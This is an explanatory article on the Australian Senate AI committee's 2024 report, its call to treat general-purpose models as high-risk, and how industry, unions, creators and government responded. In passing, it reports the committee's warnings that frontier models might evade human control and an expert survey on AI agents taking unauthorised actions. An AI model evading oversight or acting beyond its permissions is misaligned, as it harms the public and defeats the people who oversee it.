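# Reception and influence of the Australian Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence

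## The 2024 report and its call to treat general-purpose AI as high-risk

The Australian Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence spent eight months of 2024 examining how the spread of AI would affect the country, and tabled its final report on 26 November 2024. In its first three recommendations, the committee asked the government to pass a single law for high-risk AI across the economy and to name general-purpose AI models in that law as high-risk. People can use or adapt these models for many purposes, and they include the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies that build them would have had to meet binding requirements for testing, transparency and accountability.

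A select committee is a temporary body that the Senate creates for one inquiry. It can gather evidence and make recommendations, but the government need not follow them. In March 1973, the Senate resolved that governments should respond to committee reports within three months (Gill, 2023). The resolution only declared the Senate's opinion, according to an Australian Senate list of outstanding responses, though successive governments have affirmed their commitment to it. Five years after the resolution, the government had tabled just one response in line with it, according to the Australian Senate's history of its committees. The three months for the AI report ended in late February 2025, but the government did not table its response until 1 April 2026.

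The Senate set up the committee on 26 March 2024, with terms of reference that included bias and discrimination, elections, and the environment. The committee received 245 public submissions and held six days of hearings between May and September, five in Canberra and one in Sydney, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, the report's opening chapter. Two days before the first deadline of 19 September, the Senate extended the inquiry so that the committee could consider the effect of generative AI on the United States election. In October, the committee tabled an interim report on AI and democracy.

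The Parliament of Australia's *Members* page lists six senators on the committee when it reported. Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party was chair, and David Shoebridge of the Greens was deputy chair. The other members were Lisa Darmanin of Labor, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds of the opposition Liberal–National Coalition, and David Pocock, an independent. Labor held two of the six seats, so it needed support from other parties for a majority.

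### What the government had already proposed

The committee's recommendations on regulation respond to a consultation that the government opened during the inquiry. The government released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) on 5 September 2024, according to the Tech Council of Australia's *TCA Summary*. The government took comments for four weeks. A temporary expert group led the work, according to *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* by ADM+S, a research centre that had three professors in the group.

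"Guardrails" was the department's word for ten duties on the developers and deployers of high-risk AI. Organisations would have to:

- publish an accountability process
- manage risks
- govern and protect their data
- test models before release and monitor them afterwards
- keep meaningful human oversight
- tell people when AI makes decisions about them or generates what they see
- let affected people challenge the results
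- share information along the supply chain
- keep records that outsiders can check
- certify compliance through a conformity assessment

Developers of general-purpose models in particular would have to test them for dangerous capabilities, and anyone training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous emergent capabilities would have to disclose the training run to the government.

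The department offered three legal options for making these duties binding and did not choose between them. Option 1 would add the guardrails to existing laws, sector by sector. Businesses and regulators already know those laws, and a firm that works in one sector would face little duplication. But agencies could adopt the guardrails in different ways or give them low priority, and duties that apply before a product reaches the market could be imposed only where a sector's law already allowed for them.

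Option 2 would add a framework Act with common definitions and thresholds. Its provisions would take effect only when other laws referred to them, and enforcement would stay with existing regulators under their existing powers. The department warned that such duties might not apply to developers of AI models.

Option 3 was a new AI Act for the whole economy, enforceable in its own right, with an independent regulator. The department modelled it on Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and suggested that sector laws prevail where they already met the new standard. It conceded that the Act could duplicate existing obligations if it was not drafted carefully, and that finding or building a regulator would take time and money.

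The department proposed using context to decide whether a system with known or foreseeable uses was high-risk. An organisation would weigh the risks to a person's rights, health, safety and legal position, to groups, and to the economy, society, environment and rule of law, and then consider how severe and extensive the harm might be. Software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would count as high-risk, while software that fills in payroll forms from attendance data probably would not.

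The department reasoned that general-purpose models needed separate treatment because nobody can foresee everything people will do with them, and by the time a harm became foreseeable, it might be too late to prevent it. It therefore wrote that the government "proposes to apply mandatory guardrails to all GPAI [general-purpose AI] models". But elsewhere in the same document it described the category as one for "advanced, highly-capable" models only, and asked respondents whether the guardrails should cover every general-purpose model. It also suggested narrower tests as possibilities, such as a threshold of computing power (10^25 or 10^26 operations) or the advice of a scientific panel. There were foreign precedents for both approaches. The Canadian bill put duties on all general-purpose models, while the European Union's AI Act sets minimum duties for all of them and adds more for those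 that pose "systemic risk".

### The thirteen recommendations

The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) contains thirteen recommendations, which fall into six groups.

| Recommendations | Subject | What the committee asked the government to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Regulation | Pass a dedicated AI law, define high-risk uses by principles and an open-ended list, and put general-purpose models on the list |
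| 4 | Industry | Keep increasing support for Australia's own AI capability, with a focus on existing strengths and First Nations perspectives |
| 5–7 | Work | Treat AI that affects rights at work as high-risk, apply work safety law to it, and consult workers and employers |
| 8–10 | Creative work | Consult creators, make developers disclose and pay for copyrighted training material, and consider payment for AI outputs based on it |
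| 11–12 | Automated decisions | Give people a right to meaningful information about such decisions, and create a legal framework and a monitoring body for government use |
| 13 | Infrastructure | Manage the growth of AI infrastructure in a coordinated way, so that it is sustainable and in the national interest |

Recommendation 12 takes up proposals from the royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme in which the government used automated calculations to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients.

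Recommendation 1 calls for "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" in line with Option 3. Under Recommendation 2, that legislation would define high-risk uses by principles, with a non-exhaustive list of explicit examples. Recommendation 3 would put general-purpose models, "such as large language models", on the list. Recommendations 2 and 3 therefore depend on the government passing the legislation.

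### The case for a single Act

The report's second chapter, *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, sets out the committee's reasoning. The committee thought the breadth and scale of the threats called for a comprehensive response, which counted against Option 1, adapting existing laws one at a time. Citing the proposals paper and submissions to the consultation, it argued that this approach would produce siloed, inconsistent rules and make existing gaps worse.

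The committee saw merit in both of the remaining options. It said some existing laws, such as workplace and electoral law, would need amendment in any case. But it worried that if the government relied on such amendments alone, certain rights could "fall through the cracks" as ministers picked particular areas for reform, and Parliament would have to keep updating many separate statutes as the technology changed. A standalone Act would address both problems and still leave room for targeted amendments. The committee acknowledged that an Act might duplicate existing duties, but judged that wider coverage, regulatory efficiency and consistency with other jurisdictions outweighed this drawback.

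Most of this reasoning counts against Option 1 more than Option 2, since a framework Act would also supply common definitions. The department had given a better reason for preferring Option 3, that a framework Act could bind model developers only through existing regulators' powers, but the committee did not spell this out. The committee's appeal to consistency with other jurisdictions was also weaker than it looked. Of those it named, the EU, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, "including Colorado", only the EU had a comprehensive AI Act in force. Canada's bill was still before its House of Commons in September 2024, and the British government had only announced that it intended to legislate.

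The committee also associated the case for relying on existing laws "particularly" with the big technology companies, but other witnesses saw a role for them too. SBS, a public broadcaster, doubted that Australia needed standalone legislation, and the Governance Institute of Australia wanted a review of existing statutes. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, argued for adapting existing laws where appropriate and writing specific rules for the gaps.

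The committee favoured defining high-risk AI through a set of principles with examples. A list alone could be too prescriptive and miss unforeseen high-risk uses, especially in a fast-moving field, while principles alone could leave companies unsure whether the law applied to them. Combining the two would reduce both risks, and the committee noted that bodies as different as the Law Council of Australia and the Tech Council of Australia had supported this approach.

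### The case for listing general-purpose models

The committee based Recommendation 3 largely on the developers' conduct. It gave seven grounds: the lack of transparency around the models, the developers' market power, their record of avoiding accountability and regulation, what it called the "overt and explicit theft" of Australian copyright material, the scraping of personal information without consent, the breadth and scale of possible uses, and the developers' avoidance of the committee's own questions.

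Amazon, Google and Meta appeared before the committee, which then sent them detailed written questions about training data. Amazon confirmed that it had used a "limited number" of voice recordings from its Alexa home devices to improve the service. Asked about material on Kindle, Audible and Prime Video, it replied that it does not disclose specific sources of training data. The committee gave Google a list of 28 of its products and asked which had supplied user data for training. Google answered that it trains only on publicly available data and pointed to its privacy policy. Meta confirmed that it had trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007. It did not answer questions about private messages on Messenger and WhatsApp, or about photographs of children that adults had posted.

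The committee also had outside evidence of opacity. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers' disclosures on 100 indicators. In its May 2024 edition, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41. Developers were least open about data, including whether training sets contained copyrighted or personal information.

Recommendation 3 adopted the government's existing proposal to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. The committee turned that proposal, which was still open to consultation, into a firm recommendation, asked for it to be written into an Act, and set no threshold of computing power or capability. The department had justified the proposal by arguing that it was impossible to foresee what the models might do, whereas the committee gave several grounds, including breadth of use. Most of the others were complaints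 about how particular companies behave.

The proposed guardrails would have addressed only some of those complaints. They would have required developers to obtain data legally and disclose its sources, which meets the concerns about opacity and scraping fairly directly, but none of the ten deals with market power. More surprisingly, the committee's seven grounds for Recommendation 3 do not include catastrophic risk. Earlier in the chapter, the committee had warned that "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose systems whose capabilities could severely threaten public safety, might be able to design chemical weapons.

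The category was also loosely defined. The Parliament of Australia's introductory chapter gives as examples of general-purpose systems both ChatGPT-4 and AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II. In its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, the Reserve Bank of Australia had already sought clarity on points including the department's account of general-purpose AI.

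Some of the companies had objected in the consultation that compliance would be burdensome. The committee replied that a firm with the resources to develop these models has the resources to comply. That is hard to fault as an answer to Google or Meta, but it works less well for smaller firms. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had defined a developer as anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models, so a small company that adapted someone else's model could have fallen under the same duties with far less money to meet them. The department had asked for ideas on easing the burden for small and medium-sized businesses, but the committee's answer on costs did not address those businesses.

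### The dissent and the additional comments

No senator on the committee rejected an AI Act outright. In their *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds wrote that they did "not necessarily oppose" one but would use it only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not close. They relied on three submissions that the majority had also cited, from the Financial Services Council, the Governance Institute and the Digital Industry Group. Their own argument was that an AI Act would inevitably burden private business at a time when Australia's productivity growth was close to stagnant.

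They also thought the list in Recommendations 2 and 3 redundant, because sufficiently robust principles would already cover anything high-risk. This overlooks the majority's point that a list gives companies certainty even where it adds no coverage. The argument is least persuasive for general-purpose models, which the department had put in a separate category because its principles depended on foreseeable uses.

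The Coalition senators agreed more with the majority on other matters. They criticised Meta, Google and Amazon for unclear answers, and supported the recommendations on consulting workplaces, paying creators and managing infrastructure. They opposed only Recommendation 5 outright, arguing that not every use of AI by people at work is high-risk. They called the government's "complete inaction" on AI policy a disgrace. This was an exaggeration, since the government had run two consultations and issued a voluntary safety standard, but it had not legislated the guardrails two years after the release of ChatGPT.

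In additional comments for the Australian Greens, Shoebridge, by contrast, regretted that the report offered no overarching strategy to bring Australian regulation into line with the UK, Europe or California. He argued that the focus on high-risk AI had left more mainstream uses without adequate consideration, and that none of these uses was free of risk. He called for consultation on a national AI strategy, guidance against the unfair use of old contracts to acquire performers' likenesses and creative work, and a plan for the environmental effects of data centres. He also wanted automated decisions without human intervention allowed only where they left the people concerned better off.

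Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, supported every recommendation but wanted some to "go further, faster". With the Senate entering its last sitting week of 2024, and possibly of the parliamentary term, he asked the government to introduce a guardrails bill in the next sitting period. He also sought a ban on AI in electoral material before the next federal election, a bill to strengthen copyright law, and money in the next budget for a national AI safety centre. For the centre, he cited evidence from Greg Sadler of the advocacy group Good Ancestors that Australia needed a body like Britain's to study the risks of next-generation systems. The committee had heard several calls for such an institute but did not include one among its thirteen recommendations.

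## How industry, lawyers and AI safety advocates received the high-risk label

Many of the organisations with a stake in the high-risk label took a position before the committee tabled its report. The consultation on the proposals paper, which covered the same questions as Recommendations 1 to 3, had closed about seven weeks earlier. Lawyers and the technology press commented on the report within days. The Tech Council of Australia, the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA) and the advocacy group Good Ancestors do not appear to have published responses to it. Evidence for their views comes from earlier submissions and, for the Tech Council, a 2025 interview about AI law in general.

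### The first responses

Tony Sheldon, the committee's chair, presented the label as a measure against the largest developers. Startup Daily, an Australian technology news site, reported in late November 2024 that he wanted models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini to be high-risk by default. He compared the evidence from Amazon, Meta and Google to "a cheap magic trick". TechRepublic, which covers technology for business readers, also led with the criticism of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Neither outlet quoted a reply from a developer. The committee recorded that some of the companies had opposed the label in their submissions on the proposals paper, but did not name them.

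Lawyers at MinterEllison took the report as a sign of where the law was heading. In *Increased AI regulation*, a client note of 4 December, Burrett, Gordon and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that the government was free to reject an AI Act but expected the recommendation to be "highly influential". They thought an Act might raise the cost of developing and deploying AI but could simplify compliance by comparison with the existing patchwork of laws. They also warned of duplicated obligations and noted that further industry lobbying could alter the final scheme. They advised auditing AI systems within three months. A firm that sells compliance advice has some interest in treating a recommendation as a likely law, though the lawyers conceded that nobody knew how close regulation was. Their only comment on Recommendation 3 was that it would directly affect major technology companies operating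 in Australia.

The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) wrote in *AI regulation in Australia* on 1 December that the committee had covered many of the issues Canada was struggling with, including whether to adopt a law for the whole economy.

### What industry objected to

The Tech Council, whose members include Atlassian, Canva and Telstra, had opposed an overarching AI Act and a single AI regulator in its submission on the proposals paper. *Time-Consuming and Costly* (Swan, 2024), a *Sydney Morning Herald* article of 16 October, quoted the council's argument that a new regulator would take time and money to set up, discourage the rest of government from building its own skills in digital regulation, and leave expertise in silos.

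The committee also warned of silos but argued the opposite, that the rules themselves would be siloed without an Act. Both arguments could be right, because a central regulator might apply one set of rules consistently while drawing specialists away from the agencies that oversee medicine or finance.

The council's chief executive, Damian Kassabgi, held the same position after the report. He argued in 2025, in AAP's *Why Australian AI regulation could be a legal patchwork*, that Australia needed a strategy and a plan for AI but not an Act. He pointed out that invading privacy, breaching copyright and defaming people were already illegal, and wanted the government to train regulators in how current laws apply to AI. This is a reasonable answer for harms that existing law already covers, but less convincing for duties that apply before anyone is harmed. The government had concluded in January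 2024 that existing laws did not adequately prevent harms from AI.

The AIIA, whose members range from start-ups to multinationals, gave a more detailed critique. In its *Submission to the Select Committee on adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2024), made in May, it had supported regulation that was responsive and remained fit for purpose as the technology advanced. In its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), dated 4 October, it called Option 3 too heavy-handed and feared that a single Act would override reforms already under way, such as changes to privacy law on automated decisions. The proposals paper gives little support to that fear. The department had said the guardrails would not replace existing obligations, so duplication was the more realistic risk. The AIIA preferred a narrow version of Option 2 that would leave the details to technical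 standards.

The association opposed classifying general-purpose models as high-risk by default. It argued that the label would cover harmless applications, such as customer service chatbots and small language models in non-critical roles, and could stifle a young industry.

Two other business bodies had made related points in submissions to the inquiry earlier in 2024, which the committee cited, though neither was responding to the label itself. The Digital Industry Group (DIGI) urged the government to consider clarifying and strengthening existing rules before writing any specific to AI. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry worried that the EU's AI Act overlapped with European data protection law and could leave businesses with overly complex, duplicated requirements.

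Industry objected less to Recommendation 2. The Tech Council had supported defining high-risk AI by principles with a list of examples, and the AIIA proposed a similar hybrid. But the AIIA wanted a short list, and wanted AI to count as high-risk only where it posed a clear and imminent threat of harm. Its examples included social scoring used to deny people services and predictive policing based solely on profiling. An imminence test would suit those cases, but it would exclude the harms that nobody could yet foresee, which were most of what worried the department about general-purpose models.

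The AIIA also opposed making companies disclose their training data because it said this would expose trade secrets. It said testing a model's outputs was a better guide to performance. Even if that is true, output tests cannot show whether a developer obtained its data lawfully, which was one of the committee's main concerns.

### Scholars and professional bodies

Support for an AI Act came largely from outside the technology industry. In October 2024, the government released 256 of about 300 submissions on the proposals paper. Swan reported that human rights organisations, media companies and many academic institutions favoured a standalone Act, while Atlassian and the four largest banks did not. In its 2023 consultation, before the inquiry began, the government had found a similar split, with industry groups preferring to strengthen existing laws and consumer and academic groups more likely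 to want new ones.

The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024), lodged on 4 October, recommended Option 3 outright. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), by Angus, Bailo and eleven colleagues, also argued for an Act, but wanted its details to be easy to change. It proposed that Parliament legislate the basic guardrails and leave the rest to disallowable instruments, which are binding rules that the executive makes and either house of Parliament can strike down. Those instruments would determine, among other things, which general-purpose systems were high-risk. A central AI body, possibly temporary, would keep the rules up to date.

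The scholars agreed with the committee that an Act was needed, but their position differed significantly from Recommendation 3. They expected general-purpose systems to be sorted by risk, whereas the committee would have put them all on the high-risk list.

The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, was more reserved. In *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (9 October 2024), it called the proposals paper "thoughtfully prepared" and accepted that current law might not adequately remedy some of the harms.

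Two university research centres gave evidence to the inquiry, but the committee did not quote either on the high-risk label. It cited the ADM+S Centre among supporters of an oversight body that could evaluate AI models. It quoted the UNSW Allens Hub, which studies technology law, warning that officials might use AI to decide who qualifies for disability funding, even though systems built around statistical norms handle unusual cases badly. That risk comes from a particular use of AI, so a rule covering that use could address it whatever the type of model.

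Academic opinion also varied in 2025. The Human Technology Institute (HTI) at the University of Technology Sydney told the Productivity Commission in September that Australia should take a "middle course" between deliberate permissiveness and highly prescriptive law aimed at one technology. Geoff Webb of Monash University gave some support to Kassabgi's approach in the AAP article, while Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said the country should already have had a plan.

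### A model on a list of uses

In Recommendation 3, the committee asks the government to put general-purpose models on a "list of high-risk AI uses", although a model is a technology rather than a use. Screening job applicants is a use, and an employer could do it with a general-purpose language model, which could also suggest recipes, or with software built only for screening.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had avoided this confusion by putting general-purpose models in a separate category from high-risk uses. The committee merged the two into one list.

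The merger matters because the items on Recommendation 2's list are meant to be examples of what the principles already cover. The department's principles require a judgement about who might be harmed and how badly, and nobody can judge that well for a language model without knowing what it will do. Listing language models therefore adds a separate rule that makes a whole class of technology high-risk regardless of context.

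The recommendation also leaves unclear whom the rule would bind. It could make every use of a general-purpose model high-risk, even asking for a recipe, or it could place the duties on whoever develops the model. The committee probably meant the second, because it explained that "these developers" would be held to higher requirements, but someone drafting the law from the recommendation's wording alone could write either version.

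The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk uses separately from general-purpose models. According to the department's September 2024 summary of the Act, high-risk uses fall within domains such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, with exceptions for low-risk tasks such as narrow procedural work. All providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. They have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which covers significant effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society that could spread at scale. Measures of a model's capabilities include its complexity, test results and number of users.

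MinterEllison's lawyers compared the committee's proposed Act to both the EU's law and the Canadian bill. The Canadian bill is the closer match on general-purpose models. The department said that bill assumes all such models are inherently high-risk.

A tiered scheme like the EU's needs a workable way to sort models. The AIIA objected that the best-known method, the EU's threshold of 10^25 computing operations, equated computing power with risk and might soon be obsolete. The proposal from Angus and colleagues would make it easier to keep a threshold up to date, since a government could revise one set in an instrument without amending the Act, but it would not settle what to measure.

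### Dangerous models and badly behaved companies

The committee's reasons for the label make the choice of target harder to defend. Of its seven grounds, only the breadth and scale of possible applications clearly concerns what a model can do. Two concern how developers obtained their training material, by taking copyrighted work and by scraping personal information without consent. The scraping also affects the finished model, which can leak personal information from its training data. Market power, a record of avoiding regulation and evasive answers to senators are facts about the companies.

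Lack of transparency falls between the two, because secrecy is a company's choice but also prevents outsiders from assessing how dangerous a model is.

If a new developer licensed all its data, published its methods, held a tiny share of the market and answered every question from the Senate, most of the committee's grounds for the label would not apply to it. Its model would still be high-risk under Recommendation 3. The label would not cover a narrow system built by a dominant company, even if that company mistreated personal data. Copyright, privacy and competition law are better suited to those complaints.

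The committee's experience with the companies supports one part of its proposal, compulsory disclosure. If developers will not voluntarily explain what they have done, a regulator needs the power to make them. But that experience does not show that every general-purpose model is dangerous.

### A small firm's chatbot

An ordinary business can illustrate the difference between regulating models and regulating uses. Suppose a homewares retailer in Hobart with twelve employees downloads an open-weight language model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. It trains the model further on product manuals and old customer emails, then puts it on its website to answer questions about deliveries and returns.

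If guardrails depended only on how the AI is used, the retailer would probably face none. A wrong answer about a refund is annoying and might cost someone money, but the harm is limited and easy to correct.

Under Recommendation 3, the retailer's product contains a model on the high-risk list. The department's draft definition of a developer included anyone who adapts an AI model, so the retailer would qualify by training the model further. It would also be a deployer, because it uses the system to provide a service. The company that built the model would also be a developer.

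The retailer could manage some of the resulting duties, such as telling customers that they were talking to AI and giving them a way to dispute an answer. It would find it much harder to disclose the sources of the training data, because it knows where its own emails came from but may know little about what the original developer used. It would also have to test the model and certify its compliance.

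The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had anticipated this difficulty, recognising that deployers may lack the information or resources to assess how a model was trained. It wanted each duty to fall on whoever was best placed to address the risk. It asked how far a deployer should be able to adapt a model before being treated as a developer, and what obligations should apply to open-source models. The committee recommended the label without answering either question.

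The committee's argument that developers can afford to comply still applies to the company that built the model, but not to the retailer, which never paid to build one and may have chosen an open-weight model because it was cheap. Renting access to a model on someone else's servers would not necessarily help the retailer, because the draft definition also covered anyone who combines "AI models and applications". The AIIA had warned that the definitions of developer and deployer overlapped, especially for services delivered this way.

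A better definition could solve much of this. The AIIA suggested distinguishing between model developers, application developers and deployers. According to the department, the EU treats a business as the developer of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies the system or sells it under its own name. The department's summary does not include customer service among the high-risk domains, so that rule probably wouldn't apply to the retailer. If the retailer used the same model to reject job applicants, the case for regulating it would be strong, regardless of its size.

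### The case for regulating models before release

AI safety advocates had a reason for regulating models themselves, because some dangers arise in a model before anyone has chosen a use for it. The example of the retailer's chatbot does not rebut this reason. The department had explained that training can produce abilities that developers did not anticipate, and that such risks grow with larger models, more computing power and more data. Besides chemical weapons, the committee's report had mentioned frontier models that could exploit flaws in critical software or evade human control.

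A law based on uses works poorly against such abilities. It relies on users to recognise a high-risk use and accept the duties attached to it, which someone planning a chemical attack will not do. If a system escapes human control, nobody has chosen the harmful use. Only the developer can test for the ability in advance and withhold the model. With an open-weight model, the developer must do this before release, because it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

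Before the report, Good Ancestors pressed for action on AI misuse and loss of control in its submission to the inquiry, which it summarised in *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*. The group proposed an AI safety institute to evaluate advanced systems. It also wanted mandatory safety screening of synthetic DNA, which would work even if a dangerous model were already in circulation.

In *Mandatory Guardrails*, which describes its 2024 response to the proposals paper, Good Ancestors supported meaningful obligations on frontier developers. A duty to identify and manage foreseeable risks, it wrote, "could make a real difference when applied to leading AI labs". But the group did not want a single set of guardrails for all models, developers and deployers, which it expected to cause overregulation, underregulation or both. The retailer is an example of overregulation. Underregulation would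 occur if a company training a frontier model faced only rules mild enough for the retailer.

Good Ancestors and the AIIA both thought the government should distinguish between general-purpose models, although they wanted different things. The AIIA wanted to do this based on how people used the models, which leaves the problem of dangerous abilities largely unsolved.

Later evidence supported the advocates' claim that existing law was inadequate. *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), published on 19 August by the campaign coalition Australians for AI Safety, reported an expert assessment of five threats from general-purpose AI. Large majorities of the experts judged the government's measures inadequate for each threat, including 86% for misuse of open-weight models and 80% for AI agents taking unauthorised actions. These are opinions publicised by an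 advocacy group, but they bear directly on Kassabgi's argument that regulators could rely on current laws.

The safety argument justifies strict duties for developers whose models might have dangerous abilities, with testing to find out which ones do, but not for a shop that adapts a harmless model. It therefore does not show that Recommendation 3 was the right remedy. The committee could have used the argument to recommend a narrower rule for frontier models.

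## Unions, creative bodies and the fate of the work and copyright recommendations

Unions and creative bodies welcomed the committee's report much more warmly than the technology industry did. Several of its recommendations on work and copyright closely followed what they had asked for in evidence.

### Safety law and rights at work

The committee recommended that the definition of high-risk AI clearly include any use that affects people's rights at work (Recommendation 5). It asked the government to extend work health and safety law to the risks of AI in the workplace (Recommendation 6). It also called for thorough consultation with workers, employers and their organisations on whether and how to regulate AI at work further (Recommendation 7).

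The report's fourth chapter, *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*, records the complaints behind these recommendations. The Victorian Trades Hall Council described employers monitoring keystrokes and emails and tracking output in real time. The shop workers' union said rostering apps forced casual staff to keep checking for shifts and gave them no proper say over changes.

Workplace safety law appealed to many witnesses because it does not require lawmakers to predict how technology will develop. Employers must identify risks, remove or reduce them, and consult workers, whether the risk comes from a forklift or a scheduling program. Two Australian technology companies, Trellis Data and Quintessence Labs, supported applying safety law to AI.

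Extending safety laws to cover AI suits some harms better than others. The Trades Hall Council linked surveillance to overwork, stress and burnout, which are health risks in the ordinary sense. Software that unfairly rejects a job applicant is not obviously a safety problem. *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety* (Muscat, 2024) reports that the committee's chair, Tony Sheldon, presented wider safety laws as a protection for workers' rights and said an algorithm alone should not hire, roster or manage people. Recommendation 5 would probably have offered more protection, at least in hiring.

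HCAMag's *Unions express support for Senate report's recommendations* reported that Sally McManus, secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union federation, supported extending safety law. She also credited the inquiry with recognising the need to protect a right to meaningful consultation. Recommendation 7 is narrower, because it concerns consultation about future regulation. The ACTU's Joseph Mitchell had asked the inquiry for clear rights to consult and negotiate over AI in each workplace.

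The Finance Sector Union, which had lobbied for Recommendation 7, endorsed the committee's proposals, including the AI Act, and called them "a major step towards proper AI regulation", according to FST's *FSU backs Senate Committee’s key AI enforcement recommendations*. The Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance (MEAA), also a union, had told the inquiry it feared that people who lost their jobs to automation would compete for low-skilled work and drive wages down further.

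### What happened to the work recommendations

Recommendation 5 depended on a legal category of high-risk AI, which the government did not create. The government's formal response, tabled in April 2026, kept established laws, including workplace law, as the foundation for dealing with AI (Australian Government, 2026). A House of Representatives committee inquiring into the digital transformation of workplaces had reached much the same position as the senators. It wanted AI used in recruitment, pay, promotion and termination to count as high-risk, according to AFIA's *Inquiry into the Digital Transformation of the Workplace*.

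In a part of its response that covers Recommendation 6, the government pointed to a review of the model work safety laws by Safe Work Australia, the national policy body. The reviewers had received submissions about AI, and any recommendations would go to the ministers responsible for work safety. The government did not say that the committee had prompted the review, and it did not commit to changing the law.

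In response to Recommendation 7, the government promised to continue talks with business and unions on skills, help for displaced workers and workplace relations. The employment minister had already made that commitment in the National AI Plan of December 2025. Such consultation is long established in Australian workplace policy, so the government could have made the commitment without the 2024 report. The government also cited an inquiry into minimum employment standards and a review of recent labour laws, neither of which is mainly about AI.

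The government appeared to see little urgency. It quoted research by Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, which found that only 4% of the workforce was in occupations highly exposed to automation and that the largest effects were at least a decade away. The agency had based its analysis on the capabilities of GPT-4, which newer models had surpassed well before the government quoted the research.

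Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was similarly optimistic in his speech *AI in Australia's interests* on 15 July 2026. He said new official research had found high graduate employment and growth in software jobs, and that the employment minister was engaging with employers, workers and unions. He did not mention the 2024 report.

On 24 November 2026, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence made a more specific proposal. It recommended that the government encourage genuine consultation before employers introduce AI tools. This is closer to what Mitchell had wanted in 2024 than Recommendation 7 was, although encouragement would give workers no new right. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* attributes the proposal to evidence the committee heard that staff often experienced AI as something management imposed on them. It does not connect the proposal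 with the earlier Senate report.

### "Unprecedented theft"

The copyright recommendations were more ambitious. In Recommendation 8, the committee recommended that the government keep consulting creative workers and rightsholders through the Copyright and AI Reference Group, which it had set up in December 2023. Recommendation 9 would require developers to disclose their use of copyrighted works in training, license those works and pay for them. In Recommendation 10, the committee sought urgent consultation on how to pay creators when companies profit from AI outputs based on the creators' work.

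Recommendation 10 reflects an argument from the Australian Writers' Guild's collecting society and three other screen bodies that a model can write a successful screenplay only because it has learned from successful screenplays by people, so those writers should receive continuing payments. Working out who is owed money for a particular output would be much harder than licensing a known collection of scripts. The committee left the choice of mechanism to the consultation.

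Recommendation 8 describes the use of creators' work as "unprecedented theft", and creative organisations quickly repeated the phrase. The Copyright Agency (2024), which licenses published works and collects payments for their creators, quoted it in the first sentence of its response on 27 November. ScreenHub headlined its article *‘Unprecedented theft’*. The International Publishers Association used the phrase to introduce a summary from its Australian counterpart, which had welcomed the recommendations.

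The phrase was useful to these groups because it put their accusation in the words of a parliamentary committee. Sheldon also promoted it, calling the technology companies "pirates" and accusing Amazon, Meta and Google of arguably the largest theft in Australian history. In IF's *Screen industry backs government committee’s AI recommendations*, Claire Pullen of the Australian Writers' Guild said it should not take a Senate committee to establish that this was stealing.

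The phrase went further than the evidence as a statement of law. The Australian Copyright Council had told the inquiry that training on copyrighted material without a licence "may" infringe copyright, and the committee wrote that if the practice was not already unlawful, it should be. The Copyright Agency wanted a new law to compensate Australians whose works had been used to train models overseas, but maintained that existing law was adequate for AI activity within Australia. The new law would be largely unnecessary if creators could already recover that money in Australian courts.

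Other creative groups also welcomed the report. Dean Ormston, chief executive of the music rights body APRA AMCOS, said government, opposition and crossbench senators were unanimous on the need to act. He was right at least on payment, which even the dissenting Coalition senators supported. APRA AMCOS had warned that the Australian and New Zealand music industry could lose 24% of its revenue within four years if generative AI continued without licences. Screen Producers Australia also backed Recommendation 3, the high-risk label for general-purpose models, so the label had some support outside the safety and consumer groups.

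### The developers' case

At a hearing, Google's Lucinda Longcroft acknowledged that the company trained on copyrighted work without permission or payment. She argued that because copyright lasts at least 70 years, a model trained only on older material would have little information about modern events and social issues and might be biased. Amazon would not say whether it also used copyrighted work this way. Meta told the committee that its training data was too vast to document and that it could not tell for certain which publicly available material was protected by copyright.

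Longcroft's point about the value of recent material is a sound argument for access to the work, but does not explain why access should be free. The committee called the companies' appeal to Australian cultural representation "farcical" and told them to start by licensing the work. Meta's answer is a more serious practical objection to Recommendation 9, because a company cannot disclose what it never recorded. A rule could require better records for future training, but would not show what existing models were trained on.

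Some witnesses wanted copyright law changed to make it easier to train AI models. The Schools and TAFE Copyright Advisory Group, which represents educational users of copyright material, pointed out that American developers could invoke "fair use", a flexible defence that Australia lacks. Amazon Web Services suggested that strict copyright law could prevent developers from building systems on culturally relevant Australian data. The Copyright Agency replied that plenty of material was available under licence, and that rightsholders were pursuing more than 24 cases against AI developers in the United States.

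### Ruling out an exception in 2025

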